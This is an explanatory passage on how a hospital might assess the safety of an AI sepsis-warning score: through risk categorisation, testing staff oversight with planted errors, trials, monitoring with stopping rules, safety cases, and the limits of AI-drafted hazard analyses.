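A hazard analysis produces a list without probabilities, and the probability that the software fails is the hardest one to estimate. IMDRF's suggestion to set it to 1 does not mean pretending that every score is wrong. The assessor starts from a wrong score and estimates only what happens next. With the figures from the first worked example, staff go along with half of the wrong scores, and a fifth of the patients concerned come to serious harm:

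1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

One in ten patients with a wrong score is seriously harmed. A vendor's evidence that the model is accurate doesn't change that figure, which covers only patients whose scores were wrong, but the hospital can lower it by changing how the ward works. If the four-hourly check halves the share of wrong scores that staff accept, the figure falls to one in twenty.

IMDRF also suggests considering whether the software is a single point of failure, meaning that its failure alone can cause the harm. On the ward, it is close to being one for patients with low scores, who have only the evening round to protect them. IMDRF wants makers to categorise the risk before counting any safeguards, so a vendor shouldn't begin by subtracting the errors it expects nurses to catch.

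However, software that is wrong for one patient in 100 gets the same figure as software that is wrong for one in 10,000. The method helps identify which wrong outputs the ward can't cope with, but it can't show whether an update is an improvement or whether patients would be better off without the score. For those decisions, the assessor needs the error rate and the rest of the chain from output to injury.

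### When a person counts as a safeguard

The hospital will want to count its nurses as a safeguard against wrong scores. Dobbe writes that to keep a process safe, any controller needs a goal, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it, and an adequate model of how it behaves. An assessor can check whether the nurses meet these conditions.

A doctor using the software needs evidence that doesn't come from the software or its inputs. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives an example from fluid treatment. Some of the fluid a patient loses never gets into the electronic record, so software may recommend more fluid for a patient who is already waterlogged, an error the doctor can see and correct only at the bedside.

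The nurse also needs enough time to check scores at the ward's real workload, enough medical knowledge to recognise a wrong one, and the authority to overrule it without asking permission. An assessor can establish all this from rotas, training records and hospital rules. But these records show only that she could catch an error, so the hospital also has to measure how often she accepts wrong advice.

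Credit for catching errors should be assessed separately for each kind of error. Nurses might catch 80 per cent of false alarms, because they go to the bedside when they see a red name, but almost no missed warnings. Averaging the two would give the hospital credit for protecting patients like the woman in bed 12 when nobody was checking on them. If nurses have no independent information about a kind of error, they shouldn't get credit for catching it, even if they did well in an exercise, because the exercise probably contained clues that the ward doesn't.

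### From old records to the working ward

An assessor can collect the evidence in stages, putting few patients at risk until there is good reason to continue. If the software does badly at one stage, the hospital doesn't proceed to the next.

The first stage is offline testing, in which the developers run the software on old records, preferably from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. They should report the results separately by patients' age and medication. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* uses the poor results of Epic's older score to argue for open, peer-reviewed validation before hospitals adopt such software widely. Passing these tests is weak evidence of safety. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert for kidney injury that did well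 on old records but was found to make outcomes worse in real use.

In silent running, the software scores current patients, but the staff don't see the results. The Dutch sepsis model runs this way. The hospital can see what happens when readings arrive late or not at all, which may not be apparent from tidy old records. It also learns how many infections the staff miss without the score, which is the baseline for every later comparison. Because nobody acts on the predictions, they can't cause the outcomes they predict. The hospital must decide beforehand what to do about an alarming score. If someone acts on it, the test is no longer silent, but if nobody does, a patient may suffer even though the hospital had a warning.

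#### Simulation with planted errors

Researchers can put deliberate errors into a simulation to safely measure how people react to wrong advice, which silent running can't show. Festor and colleagues did this with 38 intensive-care physicians, who each saw six simulated patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. The physicians examined each patient, chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. They could then revise their doses, and they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

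Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. Physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. If requests for a senior opinion count as catching the error, the first figure rises to 92 per cent. The researcher playing the nurse sometimes used a script to argue for the unsafe dose, and changed the physician's mind only 5 per cent of the time.

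These physicians did better than people in most of the experiments described earlier, but the conditions favored good oversight. They had examined the patient and chosen a dose before they saw the advice, and there was no time pressure. The errors were extreme and made up a third of the advice. The researchers had also told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients, which may have made them more wary. Physicians on a busy ward, faced with subtler and rarer errors, would probably do worse.

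Eye-tracking of 19 of the physicians showed that they looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, but didn't look back at the monitor or chart any more often. They may have caught the errors by relying on the assessment they had already made. A nurse who sees the score before assessing the patient would have no such assessment to rely on.

Planted errors must also be real errors. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93 per cent of the researchers' safe and unsafe labels. The hospital would need a similar check. Its simulation should also include low scores for infected patients, because a nurse has least reason to investigate those errors.

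#### How many errors to plant

Suppose that nurses in the hospital's simulation follow 60 per cent of the wrong scores. The usual approximation for the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share followed and n is the number of planted errors. With 20 errors, the margin is about 21 percentage points, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 81 per cent. With 200 errors, the margin is about 7 points, and the range is 53 to 67 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors.

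A cautious assessor would use the less favourable end of the range. The best estimate is that the nurses catch 40 per cent of wrong scores, whether the test has 20 planted errors or 200, but the assessor would assume 19 per cent after 20 errors and 33 per cent after 200. This gives the hospital a reason to run a larger test.

The formula holds only if the responses are independent, but a trusting nurse is likely to follow one wrong score after another. If ten nurses each face 20 errors, and the correlation between any two responses from the same nurse is 0.2, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, and the margin of error grows from 7 points to 15. Two hundred nurses who each face one error would give a much more precise estimate.

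A simulation with a realistic error rate would also need a very large sample. If the score is wrong for one patient in 100, the hospital would need 20,000 simulated patients to include 200 errors. In practice, researchers have to make errors more common than they are on the ward, and this may make nurses more suspicious. The measured acceptance rate is then probably too low, which is another reason to use the less favourable end.

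#### Randomised trials

A randomised trial measures what happens to real patients. The hospital draws lots to decide which wards get the score, then compares the results. In one of the invented hospitals described earlier, the software cut serious harms from 24 to 21.4 a year among 10,000 patients. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a trial would need about 525,000 patients in each group, or a year's patients from 53 such hospitals.

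Missed infections are much easier to study. In the same example, the share of infected patients whom the staff overlook falls from 30 to 20 per cent, and a trial could detect this with about 290 infected patients in each group. Randomising whole wards would take more patients, because those on one ward share the same nurses. To find the missed infections, the researchers would have to test some patients in both groups whom nobody suspects of being infected.

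But a trial that counted only missed infections would make the software look too good. The false alarms in this example cause 5.4 serious harms a year, so the trial should also count unnecessary antibiotic courses and their side effects. Even then, the researchers would infer most of the effect on serious harm from the steps that lead to it.

#### Monitoring and stopping rules

A good trial result can go out of date as staff, patients and software change. The hospital therefore needs a stopping rule, meaning it decides in advance what result will make it switch the score off.

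Suppose the laboratory tests 100 randomly chosen patients with low scores every month, about an eighth of all such patients. In the earlier example, 100 of the 9,500 patients who score low in a year are infected, so the laboratory should find about one infection a month. The hospital will switch the score off if the laboratory finds five or more in a month. If the rate of missed infections has not changed, the chance that the hospital switches the score off anyway is about 5 per cent a year. If the rate triples, the chance is 21 per cent in the first month and 76 per cent within six months.

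Six months is a long time to miss three times as many infections. A lower limit would catch the problem sooner but cause more needless stops. Hospitals that use the same model could instead pool their tests and react much faster. A random sample is also poor at finding faults in small groups. If one patient in 200 takes the woman's blood-pressure drug, the laboratory will test a patient on that drug only about once every two months, so it should deliberately test more patients from small groups. The rule also works only if someone has the authority to switch the score off and the staff can manage without it.

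### Making the safety case

A safety case uses this evidence to argue that a system is safe for a stated use. The hospital's main claim might be that, on six named wards with at least one nurse for every eight patients, fewer patients are seriously harmed with version 3 of the software than would be without it. Other claims support this one, and the hospital should say what would show each of them to be wrong.

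| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts have found the main hazards | Two teams' separate analyses, compared | An incident that neither team foresaw |
| The score is accurate enough for the patients it covers | Offline tests by group, then silent running | A group with too few patients to judge |
| Nurses catch enough wrong scores | Simulation with 200 planted errors | Staffing below the level in the simulation |
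| Patients do better than before | Randomised trial that counts missed infections and needless treatment | A rise in harm that the trial didn't count |
| The hospital will notice if this changes | Monthly tests and a stopping rule | Nobody has the authority to switch the score off |

Without the last column, a team can just collect facts that favour the software. The police did this when they relied on training that many officers couldn't remember.

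Researchers have worked through part of such an argument for a real system, the AI Clinician. It learned from the records of 17,083 American intensive-care patients with sepsis, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. For each four-hour period, it suggests doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed it with AMLAS, a method that traces the hazards of a whole system to requirements for its learned part.

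They used expert opinion and published research to define four dangerous decisions. One was to give a patient with very low blood pressure little or no fluid and no drug to raise blood pressure. Another was to give the maximum dose of that drug to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. They then counted how often the doctors in the records had made these decisions and how often the software would have recommended them.

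The doctors had made one of the four decisions at about 2.2 per cent of 984,269 points in the records, and the software recommended these decisions about 6 per cent less often. Festor and colleagues then retrained the software with a penalty for each of these decisions. The new version recommended them at 1.9 per cent of the points, about 12 per cent less often than the doctors had made them.

Comparing the software with doctors was sensible, since no treatment for sepsis is free of risk. However, the 1.9 per cent comes from the training data, and the researchers tested the new version on the same four decisions they had penalised. The result shows the retraining worked, but it is weaker evidence about new patients or dangers beyond those four decisions.

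The definition of "dangerous" is also uncertain. When blood pressure was very low, the doctors withheld treatment 54 per cent of the time in a way the researchers called unsafe. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, some of those decisions were reasonable, and a program that avoids them isn't necessarily safer. The researchers call their approach "necessary but not sufficient" and describe the original AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was never meant for direct use.

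The 2025 simulation addresses a missing part of the case by testing whether doctors would stop a dangerous recommendation. But the researchers wrote the dangerous advice themselves, so the simulation can't show how many of the AI Clinician's own errors doctors would catch. Those errors might be less extreme and harder to notice. Multiplying the 1.9 per cent from one study by the 17 per cent of unsafe advice that got through in the other therefore wouldn't give the rate of dangerous treatment. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, says that most of the evidence on using AI to tailor fluid treatment still comes from old records.

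### Where to stop, and the cost of waiting

PHASE sets the boundary of the analysis by what the designers can partly control, what the analyst has information about, and what the analysis is for. Without a boundary, the analysis could go on forever, because nurses' mistakes depend on staffing, which depends on the hospital's budget, which depends on the government. These limits are practical, but a vendor could misuse the first one to leave out staffing, which it doesn't control, even though an overworked nurse relies more on the score.

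Comparing the system with current practice gives a better limit on what the analysis should cover. A factor belongs in the analysis if it affects patients differently when the ward has the score. A shortage of parking spaces delays doctors with or without the software, so the analyst can ignore it. Staffing belongs in the analysis because it changes how often nurses follow wrong scores. If the vendor can't control staffing, the safety case can state a minimum level as a condition that the hospital has to meet.

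A doctor might object instead that patients lose the benefits of good software while everyone waits for evidence. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, another sepsis warning system, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not address it. If the quick response caused all of that difference, a year's delay could lead to many deaths.

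That study compared patients whose alerts got different responses, so it doesn't show how many would have died without TREWS. Clinicians may also have responded sooner to patients they had a better chance of saving. The result makes a benefit plausible, but a trial is still needed, and there is good reason not to delay it.

The harm a delay causes depends on how many infections the staff already find by themselves, which is why the same software helped one of the hypothetical hospitals and harmed the other. A hospital can measure how many the staff find by running the software silently before anyone acts on its scores.

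A trial needn't add much delay. Most hospitals have to install software in stages, so they can choose the order of wards at random and compare wards that have the software with those still waiting. Where current care is very poor, such as in a clinic with no doctor at night, it may be reasonable to start using the software with less evidence, as long as the clinic has a stopping rule.

Assessors can also compare the software with alternatives other than current practice. For the same price, the hospital might be able to hire another nurse, who could prevent more harm.

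### Using AI to do the assessment

Safety engineers have begun to review hazard analyses that language models have drafted for them. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical preprint, that the first draft can narrow the range of hazards that reviewers consider. They look for the kinds of hazard it contains, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard they think of that isn't in it. Managers also allow less time for the review because the draft appeared so quickly. As a result, reviewers can miss hazards that the draft omits, an error of omission like the nurse's.

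The drafts also contain many visible errors. Siddique cites a study in which an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. In another study, which used four leading models to automate a method from the process industries, only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios they produced were valid. Reviewers can correct a wrong entry, but the draft gives them no sign that a hazard is missing.

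Siddique puts the argument into a formula for the share of hazards that the draft and one reviewer find together:

share found = a + (1 − a) × s × h

Here a is the share that the AI finds, h is the share that a person would find alone, and s is the fraction of the person's ability that remains after reading the draft under time pressure. With a = 0.65, h = 0.85 and s = 0.10, a reviewer with the draft finds 0.68, well below the 0.85 that a person would find without it.

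Siddique chose these numbers as illustrations and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, so the drop from 85 to 68 per cent follows from the assumptions. Siddique also states that the AI would have to find at least 74 per cent of the hazards by itself for the review to match a person working alone, but the formula gives 84 per cent. The arrangement that Siddique uses for comparison, in which people and the AI work separately, finds 88 per cent of the hazards but has three people. With three reviewers, the first arrangement would find 73 per cent.

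It is still sensible for people to write their own analysis first and then ask the software what they have missed. They may lose a little time on bad suggestions, but they may also learn of another hazard. Siddique calls for controlled studies of the different arrangements. The hospital could run a small one by giving several teams the same description of the ward, and giving half of them a language model's draft as well. It could then count how many teams in each half think of the blood-pressure drug.
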